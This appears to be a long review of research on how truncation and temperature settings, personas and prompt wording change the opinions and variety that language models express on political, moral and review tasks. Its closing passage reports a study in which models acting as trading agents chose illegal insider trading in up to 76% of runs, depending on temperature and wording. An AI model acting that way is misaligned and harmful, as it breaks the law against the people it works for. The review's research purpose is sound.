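The base model's answers are considerably worse than those of its tuned versions. Karouzos and colleagues measured 56% accuracy on school mathematics for the Olmo 3 base model and 93% for Think. A model judge preferred both tuned versions to the base model on more than 80% of PRISM prompts. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average, but scored only 50% to 61% on the mathematics problems. Yang (2026) describes the same trade-off between diversity and quality in *Beyond Surface Alignment* and proposes switching between a base model and its tuned counterpart from token to token.

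A base model may express a minority view without a wider threshold. Suppose only 40% of its outputs answer the question about executions, and a fifth of those answers support executions. Support then appears in 8% of all outputs, about 40 times as often as in the tuned model with β = 0.1. An ordinary threshold will usually keep views that common, so loosening it would mainly add rarer positions and garbled text.

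## Political tests and opinion surveys under different sampling settings

Researchers who measure a model's opinions usually give it a fixed list of answers, such as "agree" and "disagree". The model can then state its position in one token, so a truncation rule that removes that token also removes the opinion from the possible answers. Most experiments with such questions have varied temperature, and only a few have varied top-k or top-p. Sampling settings mostly had small effects on average scores, but they had clearer effects on the spread of answers, which matters more for minority views.

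### When one token is the whole stance

The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, includes the proposition that the death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. Suppose a model must reply with the number of its answer and gives "disagree" a probability of 0.62, "strongly disagree" 0.30, "agree" 0.06 and "strongly agree" 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the common rules have these effects:

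| Rule and setting | Answers kept | Support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k 2; top-p 0.9; min-p 0.1 | disagree, strongly disagree | 0 |
| Top-k 3; top-p 0.95; min-p 0.05 | the same and agree | 6.1% |
| Top-k 4; top-p 0.99; min-p 0.02 | all four | 8% |

In an essay, a model could still express support for executions through other phrasing after truncation removed one word. This question allows no other phrasing, so at a top-p of 0.9, a researcher could ask it a million times and never see a supportive answer.

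Top-k behaves differently from the other rules on these questions. If the four numbers are the model's four most likely tokens, any k of 4 or more keeps every answer. In that case, raising k from 20 to 50 can't restore a minority answer, because k = 20 hadn't removed any.

Many opinion surveys of models involve no sampling. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the standard method, which is to read the model's probabilities for the answer tokens, such as "A" and "B", and rescale them to sum to 1. This is itself a kind of truncation, because it discards every token except the permitted answers, all of which it keeps, however unlikely. Researchers with these probabilities can also calculate what a given top-p or min-p would have removed, without running the model again.

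When researchers do sample, the truncation threshold affects their results. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) discusses how to infer a model's confidence from the consistency of its answers. It warns that a top-p near 0 would make almost any model look consistent, and recommends a top-p of 1 because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### The factor analysis of the Political Compass Test

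The Political Compass Test converts answers to 62 propositions into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to +10. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of an experiment change these scores. It uses instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Mistral with 4 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

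Each model took the test with ten wordings of the instruction and two values each of top-k, temperature and beam count, the number of partial texts that beam search tracks. That makes 80 tests per model, 40 at each value of a setting. The researchers then fine-tuned each model separately on eight datasets and repeated the tests, for a total of 2,693 results. The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of differences at least this large if the factor had no effect:

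| Factor | Score | Gemma | Llama 3 | Falcon | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Social | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Top-k | Economic | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Temperature | Social | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Temperature | Economic | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Beam count | Social | 0.56 | 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| Beam count | Economic | 0.57 | 0.31 | < 0.0001 | 0.48 |
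| Prompt wording | Social | < 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prompt wording | Economic | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.01 | < 0.0001 |
| Fine-tuning | Social | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Fine-tuning | Economic | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.58 | < 0.0001 |

Neither top-k nor temperature had a significant effect on any model. The researchers write that beam count mattered only for Falcon, but their results also show an effect on Llama 3's social score. They also write that no decoding setting mattered on 8 Values, a similar quiz they used as a check. But in their results for that quiz, beam count had a significant effect on all four of Falcon's scores and on one score each for Llama 3 and Mistral. These discrepancies don't affect the top-k result, because beam count is not a truncation setting.

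Fine-tuning moved the scores even when the training text was not about politics. Training Mistral on summaries of scientific papers shifted its economic score by 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 points for summaries of political news.

The effect of wording confirms an earlier finding by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, who wrote the ten instructions for *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They ran every test at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain their results. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions.

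Röttger and colleagues also showed how much the answers depend on forcing the model to choose. When they listed the options but did not require the models to pick one, five of the ten models gave at most one valid answer. Most invalid replies included a statement that an AI has no personal opinions. An instruction to pick an option therefore moves a lot of probability onto the answer tokens before any truncation rule applies.

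### What the factor analysis could have missed

The factor analysis is good evidence that top-k and temperature did not greatly shift these models' average scores, but much weaker evidence about minority stances, since a model can gain minority answers while its average stays the same. For example, if a wider threshold added 5% agreement to one proposition where agreement counts as left-wing and to another where it counts as right-wing, these changes would roughly cancel in the economic score, although both propositions would now have a minority answer. Kamal and colleagues also ran each combination of prompt and settings only once, so they couldn't measure how much the answers varied when nothing else changed.

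Their statistical test was not very sensitive either. It compared the two settings' average scores and treated the variation among prompts as noise. If scores varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, a shift of 0.3 points would not reach significance with 40 tests per setting, even if it occurred at every prompt. Comparing the settings prompt by prompt would have removed this noise.

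The settings may have changed almost none of Falcon's and Mistral's answers. On 8 Values, both models' F-statistics for temperature and top-k were around 10⁻²⁸ or smaller, which is rounding error, so the average scores must have been identical at both values of each setting. Either the models were nearly certain of every answer, or the settings had no effect on how the software chose tokens. Kamal and colleagues do not give the two top-k values, and if both were 4 or more, top-k may not have removed any answer options.

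The experiments did not vary top-p or min-p, which can remove one of four answer options at common settings, so the result can't be extended to these rules without further evidence.

### Top-p in a simulated European survey

Geng, He and Trotta (2024) did vary top-p in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, an experiment in which models answered as participants in the European Social Survey. A typical prompt gave a person's sex, birth year and country, then asked how far they agreed with a statement on a five-point scale. The nine statements covered topics such as gay rights, income differences and conspiracy theories. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 16,132 real respondents from Germany, Greece, Bulgaria and Italy.

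The researchers compared the simulated answers with the real ones using a score they call the J-index:

J = Σ min(human share, model share) / Σ max(human share, model share)

The sums run over the five answers, and the researchers pool them across groups of similar people. J is 1 if the two distributions match and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose 30% of people agree strongly, 40% agree, 10% are neutral, 15% disagree and 5% disagree strongly. A model that always answers "agree" would score 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. A model that answers "agree strongly" 20% of the time, "agree" 70% and "neutral" 10% would score 0.7 / 1.3 = 0.54.

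When Geng and colleagues lowered top-p from 0.9 to 0.2 for GPT-3.5, the match worsened in all 72 combinations of country, statement and prompt. The average J-index fell from 0.29 to 0.21 with the basic prompt, and from 0.30 to 0.25 with a prompt that also gave the person's occupation.

The error in the average answer sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. On the claim that a small secret group makes all the major decisions in world politics, the simulated Germans' average differed from the real one by 0.49 points at a top-p of 0.9 and by 0.35 points at 0.2, but the J-index for that question fell from 0.33 to 0.17. Someone who compared only averages, as in the Political Compass analysis, would have concluded that the tighter threshold made the simulation more accurate.

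This is direct evidence that a truncation threshold can remove opinions, though the tighter setting was extreme. If five answers share all the probability, the most likely one has at least 0.2, so a top-p of 0.2 always keeps only that answer. Any remaining variety came from differences between the people described in the prompts. The experiment therefore compared an ordinary threshold with something close to greedy decoding. It did not test whether raising top-p from 0.9 to 1 would recover more answers, which matters more to someone looking for minority views.

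Geng and colleagues concluded that sampling settings affect the simulation, but not fundamentally. Even at the maximum temperature, GPT-3.5's answers varied less than people's. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and there seems to be no comparable top-p test of a recent model on political questions.

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports a null result for the same top-p setting, but it tested preferences between designs rather than moral or political questions. With top-p at 0.2, the simulated preferences differed significantly from real ones in 38% of tasks, about the same as at the default setting. The entropy of the preferences also stayed high, averaging 0.94. If this variety had come from repeated draws of a single answer token, a top-p of 0.2 would have eliminated nearly all of it. The variety must therefore have had another source, such as differences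 between prompts, so the result provides little evidence about single-token opinions.

### Political signal and volatility across temperatures

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, studied models' average positions on the Political Compass and the variation around them. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, giving each model 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, option order and other features.

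The test's scoring formula is not public, so the researchers submitted 372 sets of random answers to its website and worked out the formula from the scores. Their reconstruction predicted new scores almost perfectly. With it, they could calculate a model's expected score and its variance directly from the probabilities of the four answers, without drawing any samples. They divided the variance of a score C over prompt configurations s into two parts:

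Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first part, which the researchers call response entropy, measures how much the score would vary if the same prompt were repeated. The second part, prompt sensitivity, measures how much the expected score changes from one prompt to another.

As Debevc and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, response entropy rose and the political signal weakened, while total volatility stayed roughly flat. Variation between draws therefore replaced variation between prompts, because a high temperature pushes all four answers towards equal probability, whatever the prompt. A model that answered entirely at random would on average land near the centre of the compass, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. That average would not make the model a moderate, since it would produce every possible stance.

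The study used no truncation, but its reconstructed formula can be used to estimate how much truncation could change the economic score. The score depends on 18 propositions, and moving from one extreme answer to the other changes it by 1.11 points per proposition on average. Suppose a model strongly disagrees with each proposition 95% of the time and strongly agrees 5% of the time. If a threshold removes the 5%, each proposition's expected contribution changes by about 0.056 points. The total change would be about 1 point if all 18 changes moved the score in the same direction, but much smaller if some moved it left and others right, even though truncation had removed the minority answer to every proposition.

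A threshold can also exaggerate differences between prompts. Suppose "agree" has a probability of 0.06 under one wording and 0.04 under another, with "disagree" taking the rest. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps "agree" for the first wording and removes it for the second, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 6. At 0.99, "agree" is kept for both and the gap stays at 2 points. Some of the prompt sensitivity in sampled surveys may therefore come from the threshold, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

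### Why random answers don't recreate a varied public

Researchers who simulate surveys want different simulated people to hold different views, and they also want each person's answers to vary. These are separate goals, and sampling settings mainly affect how much each person's answers vary.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had open-weight models reproduce real people's choices between pairs of policy proposals. The main experiment used 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chilean adults, and the model received a description of each person. The researchers mapped people and proposals in two dimensions, with people who made similar choices close together, and measured how widely the simulated people were spread.

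The simulated publics in Chile, France and Brazil were far too uniform, with only 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance in the main comparisons. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased that share only from 2.8% to 3.1%. By contrast, swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of choices, and labelling the ends of the left–right scale in the person's description changed 21% to 28%. The labels made the political divisions more like the human ones but did not restore the missing variety.

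A limitation is that 0.7 still sharpens the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't show what happens at a temperature of 1 or above.

Even so, a wider threshold probably would not restore the missing variety. If a model gives every simulated Chilean a 10% chance of choosing the less popular proposal, truncation may hide these choices. A wider threshold would bring them back, but they would be scattered at random across people and questions. Twenty such choices rarely add up to a recognisable outlook, such as consistent support for free markets, so the simulated people would remain close together on the map and form no coherent minorities, even though their individual answers would vary more.

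Other temperature experiments also found little change:

| Study | Questions | Temperatures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* | Survey answers from four closed models | Several alternatives | Limited differences that did not alter the main conclusions |
| *Expressing Social Emotions* | Ratings of emotions in three cultures (not political) | 0.2 to 2.0 | Ratings stayed largely stable, but output often broke the required format |
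| Vo and colleagues | "Randomly choose: Trump or Biden", asked of GPT-4o | 0, 0.7 and 1.5 | Almost always Biden at 0, and still more than half at 1.5 |

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) warns that providers define temperature on their own scales, so the same value may not produce the same amount of randomness in two models.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that higher temperatures broke the response format before they changed the ratings. At a temperature of 1.5, the researchers had to skip more than 70% of the open models' responses. Many prompts produced nearly identical ratings at every temperature that gave usable output, which suggests that other ratings had very little probability. For these prompts, loosening the truncation threshold at a temperature of 1 would restore almost nothing.

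The Trump–Biden result in *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) is less surprising given that temperature preserves the ranking of tokens. When the choice is between two single tokens, the more likely one stays above 50% at any temperature. Changing top-k, top-p or min-p could not make Trump the more common answer to the same prompt either.

Vo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers were also concentrated when questions asked for a preference. At its default temperature of 0.7, it gave its most common answer to each question 89% of the time on average. The remaining 11% went to other options, so at least some of these questions had alternatives that an ordinary truncation threshold would keep.

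### A better match to people, with more invalid answers

The best evidence for more permissive sampling comes from Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They compared model answers with those of real respondents on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social, political and religious values. They told Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to answer as a member of a group, such as conservatives or Germans, and sampled 500 answers per question. They did the same with OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions fine-tuned on posts from Reddit communities for such groups.

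The researchers measured the distance between the human and model answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and repeated the experiment at five temperatures. The table shows three of them:

| Temperature | OpinionGPT: distance | OpinionGPT: variance | Phi-3 with group prompts: distance | Phi-3 with group prompts: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.068 |
| 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.108 | 0.224 | 0.073 |
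| 1.0 | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.213 | 0.078 |

The distance fell with each increase in temperature, by a total of 14% for OpinionGPT and 9% for Phi-3 with group prompts. Higher temperatures also reduced the number of questions on which nearly every sample gave the same answer. Phi-3's answers still varied less than people's, while OpinionGPT's often varied more.

This improvement is more relevant to truncation than results from very high temperatures are. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 removes the sharpening and returns the sampler to the model's own probabilities, and loosening truncation also moves it toward those probabilities. The study therefore supports the view that cautious sampling settings hide opinions a model would otherwise express. It doesn't show how many opinions a top-p of 0.9 or 0.95 would hide at a temperature of 1.

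A smaller distance from people's answers also doesn't prove that the right opinions came back. Suppose people's answers split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and a model always gives the most popular one. Half of its probability is misplaced. If the model shifted 5 percentage points to each of the other three answers, regardless of their popularity, the misplaced share would fall to 35%. Spreading answers out at random can therefore improve the match when they start out too concentrated on one option.

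Invalid answers also increased markedly, especially from OpinionGPT, so Williams and colleagues settled on a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise. At that setting, 5% to 6% of answers from Phi-3 with group prompts were invalid, as were 6% to 14% of OpinionGPT's, depending on the group. The researchers excluded these answers from the comparison. Such exclusions can change the apparent balance of opinion, and the same risk applies when the truncation threshold is widened.

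Even at a temperature of 0.9, Phi-3 with group prompts gave the same answer in all its valid samples on 6 to 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the group. With nearly 500 samples and no truncation threshold, the true probability of any other answer was probably below about 0.6%. If there was only one other possible answer, that corresponds to roughly 1% at a temperature of 1. Raising top-p from 0.95 to 0.99 would usually not admit an answer that rare.

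### Models that keep more uncertainty

How much variation a wider threshold could add also depends on the model. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks for ratings from 0 to 5 on 30 items about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty. Each model played 100 characters and answered every item ten times per character at a temperature of 0.1. The researchers defined robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings.

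Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108 for robustness, while DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast scored about 3.3. Those scores correspond to average standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.30 points. If one answer in ten differed from the rest by a single point, the standard deviation for that item would be 0.32. A typical item for the least robust models varied about this much. Claude's ratings therefore changed on only about 3% of items. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness on a logarithmic scale, and model size had no clear effect. Costa and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in post-training, the tuning stages after pretraining.

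Because this test used a temperature of 0.1, a model could be almost perfectly consistent in it and still have substantial minority ratings under ordinary sampling. That temperature raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power, so a rating with a 30% probability at a temperature of 1, against 70% for the alternative, would appear only about once in 5,000 answers. Claude's results are therefore not enough to conclude that it has no minority ratings for a wider threshold to admit.

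The less robust models are easier to interpret. If only two ratings are plausible, one that appears in a tenth of answers at a temperature of 0.1 must have a probability of about 44% at a temperature of 1. Many of these models' ratings must therefore have been close to ties. Any common truncation threshold would keep both answers in a near tie, so loosening it would add little to what users already see. Differences in how providers implement temperature could account for part of the gap between model families. Also, two neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 5, often express the same stance with different strength.

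Costa and colleagues read the probabilities of the six ratings directly from five OpenAI models instead of sampling repeatedly. They used these probabilities to calculate robustness at a range of temperatures, and found that it fell rapidly as temperature rose. Checks with 50 real samples per item at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 agreed well with the calculations. A researcher could study truncation the same way, by taking the probabilities at a temperature of 1, applying a top-p of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and counting how many moral ratings each setting deletes. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so very rare ratings would sometimes be missing, but a modestly higher top-p would exclude those ratings anyway.

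## Open-ended answers: changing the sampler compared with changing the prompt

A model can reach an opinion in more ways when it writes freely than when it chooses from a list of options, but its views are harder to count because researchers have to label what each finished text argues. Several groups have done this while making sampling more random, rewording the prompt, or both. Only two of them changed a truncation threshold, and neither asked moral questions; the others used temperature.

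### Book reviews at four values of top-p

The closest direct test is *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024), in which five models reviewed 742 books from Goodreads, a website where readers post reviews. A review's verdict is a stance because another reader could hold the opposite one, though it is not a moral stance.

The researchers sampled ten reviews per book at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 and at top-p values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00. They dropped incoherent reviews, and a classifier labelled the rest as positive or negative. They then counted the books whose reviews were more than 95% positive. With at most ten reviews per book, that means every review was positive. These are the results at a temperature of 1.2 with no truncation:

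| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews | Negative reviews overall, at least |
|---|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% | 30% |
| Llama-2 (base model) | 5.9% | 25% |
| Vicuna (Llama-2 tuned on example conversations) | 44.7% | 8% |
| Llama-2-chat (preference-tuned) | 82.1% | 2% |
| Llama-2-chat, writing as celebrities | 58.1% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, writing as celebrities | 98.9% | 0.1% |
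| GPT-4 | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-4, writing as celebrities | 97.6% | 0.2% |

The last column follows from the one before it. If 2% of Llama-2-chat's reviews were negative and these were spread randomly across the books, about 82% of books would have no negative reviews among their ten (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). If negative reviews clustered on certain books, their overall share would have to be higher to leave the same 82% of books without one.

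Truncation can't explain the missing criticism, because these reviews were sampled without truncation and at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common than they are under the model's own probabilities. None of GPT-4's 7,420 coherent reviews were classified as negative. The true rate of negative reviews was probably below 0.04%, although a classifier with only two labels may count a mildly critical review as positive.

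Wu and colleagues plotted the reviews' sentiment at every combination of settings. For Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, raising either top-p or temperature made the sentiment somewhat more varied, but even at the loosest setting it was far more positive than in people's reviews. The OpenAI models' reviews stayed overwhelmingly positive at every setting. Sampling could not be loosened much further, since about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were already incoherent at a temperature of 1.5 without truncation.

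Vocabulary responded much more clearly. The table shows how many different words each model used across all its reviews:

| Model and temperature | Top-p 0.90 | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.98 | Top-p 1.00 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat, 0.5 | 18,900 | 19,041 | 19,145 | 19,275 | 2% |
| Llama-2-chat, 1.0 | 21,295 | 22,024 | 23,181 | 24,738 | 16% |
| Llama-2-chat, 1.2 | 23,509 | 25,742 | 28,532 | 33,908 | 44% |
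| GPT-3.5, 1.0 | 17,044 | 17,543 | 17,960 | 18,674 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, 1.2 | 17,368 | 18,077 | 18,894 | 21,059 | 21% |

At a temperature of 1.2, raising GPT-3.5's top-p from 0.90 to 1.00 added 21% more words, but every book still had only positive reviews at 1.00. This is the best direct evidence that a higher top-p can add wording without adding a stance. Some of the new words may be misspellings, so the gain in useful wording may be smaller. Llama-2-chat's topics were also biased in the same way at all four top-p values. For example, it wrote too little about killers and robberies and too much about the book as a bestseller or memoir.

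The researchers also tried putting most of the randomness at the start of a review, when the verdict may still be open. They lowered the temperature from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, which produced less variety in sentiment and topic than a constant 1.2. But at a temperature of 10 without truncation, the first words are close to random, so the result is weak evidence about what a milder increase at the start would do.

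The base model came much closer to human reviewers than its tuned versions did. Some of its apparent balance could come from text that was not a review, since the classifier labelled everything as positive or negative. The gap between 5.9% and 82.1% is still far larger than any sampler effect Wu and colleagues report, and it fits the evidence that tuning removes most of what a looser threshold might otherwise let through.

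Changing the prompt helped Llama-2-chat but hardly affected the OpenAI models. The researchers asked for a review in the style of one of ten celebrities, including Margaret Atwood, Serena Williams and Trevor Noah. GPT-4 had themed the list around "diverse book reviews" rather than harsh critics, and many of these people might well praise a popular book. Asking for a negative review would presumably have produced one, but the researchers did not try this.

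### Personas and temperature in newer models

In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) used Goodreads again, with five newer models. They compared a plain request at temperature 0.7, the same request at 1.5, and 300 personas, which are short descriptions of the person the model should write as. They did not vary truncation.

Besides sentiment, they measured what each review discussed. They split 1,000 human reviews of each book into sentences and clustered the sentences into aspects, such as remarks about the plot or the author. They then described every review by its mix of aspects and grouped the mixes into five "perspectives" per book. Coverage is the share of these perspectives that appeared in a model's reviews.

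| Reviewer | Negative, T = 0.7 | Negative, T = 1.5 | Negative, personas | Coverage, T = 0.7 | Coverage, T = 1.5 | Coverage, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4% | 6% | 17% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28% | 27% | 37% | 29% | 29% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 17% | 32% | 32% | 36% | 38% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 5% | 8% | 15% | 38% | 45% | 44% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% | 36% | 30% | 43% | 52% | 40% |

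About 49% of human reviews were negative, and a separate set of human reviews covered 98% of the perspectives. Majer and colleagues report sentiment as an average between −1 and 1. The percentages of negative reviews here are estimated from those averages, assuming that nearly every review scored close to −1 or 1, as the published standard deviations suggest.

More than doubling the temperature changed the share of negative reviews by at most about 3 or 4 points, while personas raised it by 9 points or more in four of the five models. In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, personas made reviews slightly more positive, and temperature did better on both measures. The researchers write that personas beat temperature on coverage of individual aspects in every model, but their results show the reverse for both OLMo models.

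Coverage of perspectives is closer to framing than to stance, because it depends on what a review talks about. In one of the researchers' examples, a sentence recommending a book is in the same cluster as one doubting that the book belongs on a list of must-reads. The sentiment figures are therefore more relevant to whether a model's verdict changes.

A higher temperature can also weaken the effect of personas. Debevc and colleagues found that different personas' average positions on the Political Compass were less spread out at higher temperatures, so combining personas with a very high temperature could lose some of the contrast between them.

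### Asking for four different answers at once

The largest comparison of sampling with prompting concerns everyday requests to chatbots. For Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences among model responses, Zhang and colleagues studied whether people prefer different values in a chatbot's replies and whether models' replies cover that range. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

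They used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

Each participant saw 20 of 60 ordinary prompts, such as requests for advice or travel tips, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the responses, one leaning towards each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was a default reply from Llama 3.3 70B. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but sizeable groups leaned towards each combination of values.

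The researchers then collected 20 replies to each prompt from each of 21 models at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced one and judged which better expressed a given value. On the prepared responses, its judgements matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, all 21 models leaned almost exclusively towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

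People who build preference datasets usually show annotators up to four replies, so the researchers checked how often a set of four contained at least one reply expressing each value:

| How the four replies were produced | At least one traditional reply | At least one survival reply |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate samples at temperature 1 | 15% | 30% |
| One request for four replies with diverse values | 60% | 53% |

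These figures are averages across the models. Coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. The request for diverse values named none of the four, yet it raised coverage of some without lowering coverage of others.

The figures for separate samples also allow a rough estimate of how common the missing values were. If every prompt had the same chance of a traditional reply, 15% coverage would imply a chance of about 4% per sample, and a user would need about 23 separate samples to match the 60% that one request for four replies achieved. For survival values, the chance would be about 8.5% per sample, and a user would need eight or nine samples. Some prompts probably elicit these values much more often than others, in which case extra samples would help less on the remaining prompts.

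Zhang and colleagues call the method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Separate samples all start from the same prompt and probabilities, so a model with a strong default can give that default four times. When it writes all four replies in one answer, it continues from text that includes the instruction to vary them and the replies it has already written. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the instruction and how much from writing the replies together.

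The missing replies affected training. The researchers built three preference datasets from the same prompts. They sampled the replies from one model for the first dataset and from 21 models for the second. For the third, one model wrote all the replies to a prompt together, under the diversity instruction. In each dataset, a GPT-4o judge picked the reply closest to a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices and measured how often the judge preferred the fine-tuned models' replies to the originals'.

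With separately sampled replies, the fine-tuned models won only slightly more often than chance, even when the replies came from 21 models. With replies written together, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training examples and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that the training methods could learn the judge's preferences once the dataset contained replies that differed, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would prefer the new replies.

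The researchers used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 annotators from the five countries made 233,319 comparisons. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so other researchers can see where annotators disagree.

### A top-p test with simulated users

The other study that varied top-p comes from website design. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could stand in for people in "first click" tests, where participants see a picture of a web page and choose where they would click to complete a task. They had data from 12 real tests with 3,431 participants, who also answered follow-up questions, some in their own words.

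In the main setup, the model received a description of the whole group and wrote how many of its members would choose each option. Lowering top-p from 1 to 0.2 made no significant difference to the clicks or the multiple-choice answers. It reduced the average embedding distance between free-text answers from 0.70 to 0.65, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 instead reduced it to 0.66. The average distance between people's answers was 0.76.

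This is weaker evidence than it looks that truncation hardly matters, because the setup made a large effect unlikely. GPT-4.1 described a varied crowd within a single answer, so the variety did not depend on differences between samples. Even with a sampler that always took the most likely token, the model could write "60 people click the menu and 40 click the search box". The study also ran each setting only once, after early trials had shown little difference between runs.

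Their other comparison is more informative about separate samples. When GPT-4.1 simulated the participants one at a time, with temperature and top-p both at 1, it chose an average of 1.16 different options per task, compared with 5.38 for the group prompt and 9.00 for real people. The embedding distance between free-text answers also fell to 0.30. Truncation was not removing other choices, because top-p was at its maximum. Giving each simulated person a detailed profile did not make up for the missing variety.

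These tasks involved clicking on menus rather than making moral judgements, and many had an intended answer. But as in the Community Alignment study, asking for several different answers produced variety that repeated, unrestricted sampling did not.

### Consistency across repeated moral answers

Two studies sampled repeated answers to moral questions and measured how much the underlying values changed. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked small open-weight models for long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 63 survey questions on topics such as crime and automation. One dilemma is whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. The models had to list a fixed number of arguments, starting with those based on the values they ranked highest.

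GPT-4o matched each argument to values such as honesty or privacy, and the researchers ranked the values by how early they tended to appear. They repeated this ten times at a temperature of 0.9 and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was generally higher in tuned models than in their base versions, and higher for everyday dilemmas than for survey topics.

The survey set had 63 questions and the dilemma set had 1,360, so each survey ranking rested on far fewer arguments and would vary more by chance. The lower agreement among the survey rankings may therefore reflect chance, and not that ordinary sampling brings out more variety on political subjects. The rankings also pool all the questions in a set. A model could change sides on several dilemmas and still favour honesty over privacy overall, so high agreement doesn't mean that individual verdicts stayed the same.

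In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) compared repeated sampling with rewording. For 500 moral questions, they collected five answers to the same wording and five answers to different paraphrases, at a range of temperatures. They then had a model write out the moral rule behind each answer and used embeddings to score how similar the rules were.

Consistency fell as the temperature rose when the wording of a question stayed the same, but temperature had little effect when the question was paraphrased. The first result is almost inevitable, because a very low temperature gives nearly the same answer every time, so consistency starts near its maximum. The second suggests that paraphrasing had already introduced so much variation that a higher temperature added little. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that moral consistency is a property of the model and not of the sampler. Their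 score doesn't distinguish dissimilar rules that conflict from those that address different parts of a question, so it doesn't show how often the models changed sides.

### When temperature changes a decision

The clearest evidence that sampling affects more than wording comes from an insider-trading scenario. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave seven models the role of a trading agent that could break the law by acting on inside information. They ran the scenario 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 1. In a separate test at temperature 0.7, they changed details that should not matter morally, such as company names, tool names and sentence structure.

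| Model | Rate of illegal trading across temperatures | Spread across temperatures | Spread across rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% to 53.3% | 48 points | 70.7 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% to about 30% | about 28 points | 48.7 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76% | 17 points | 71.3 points |
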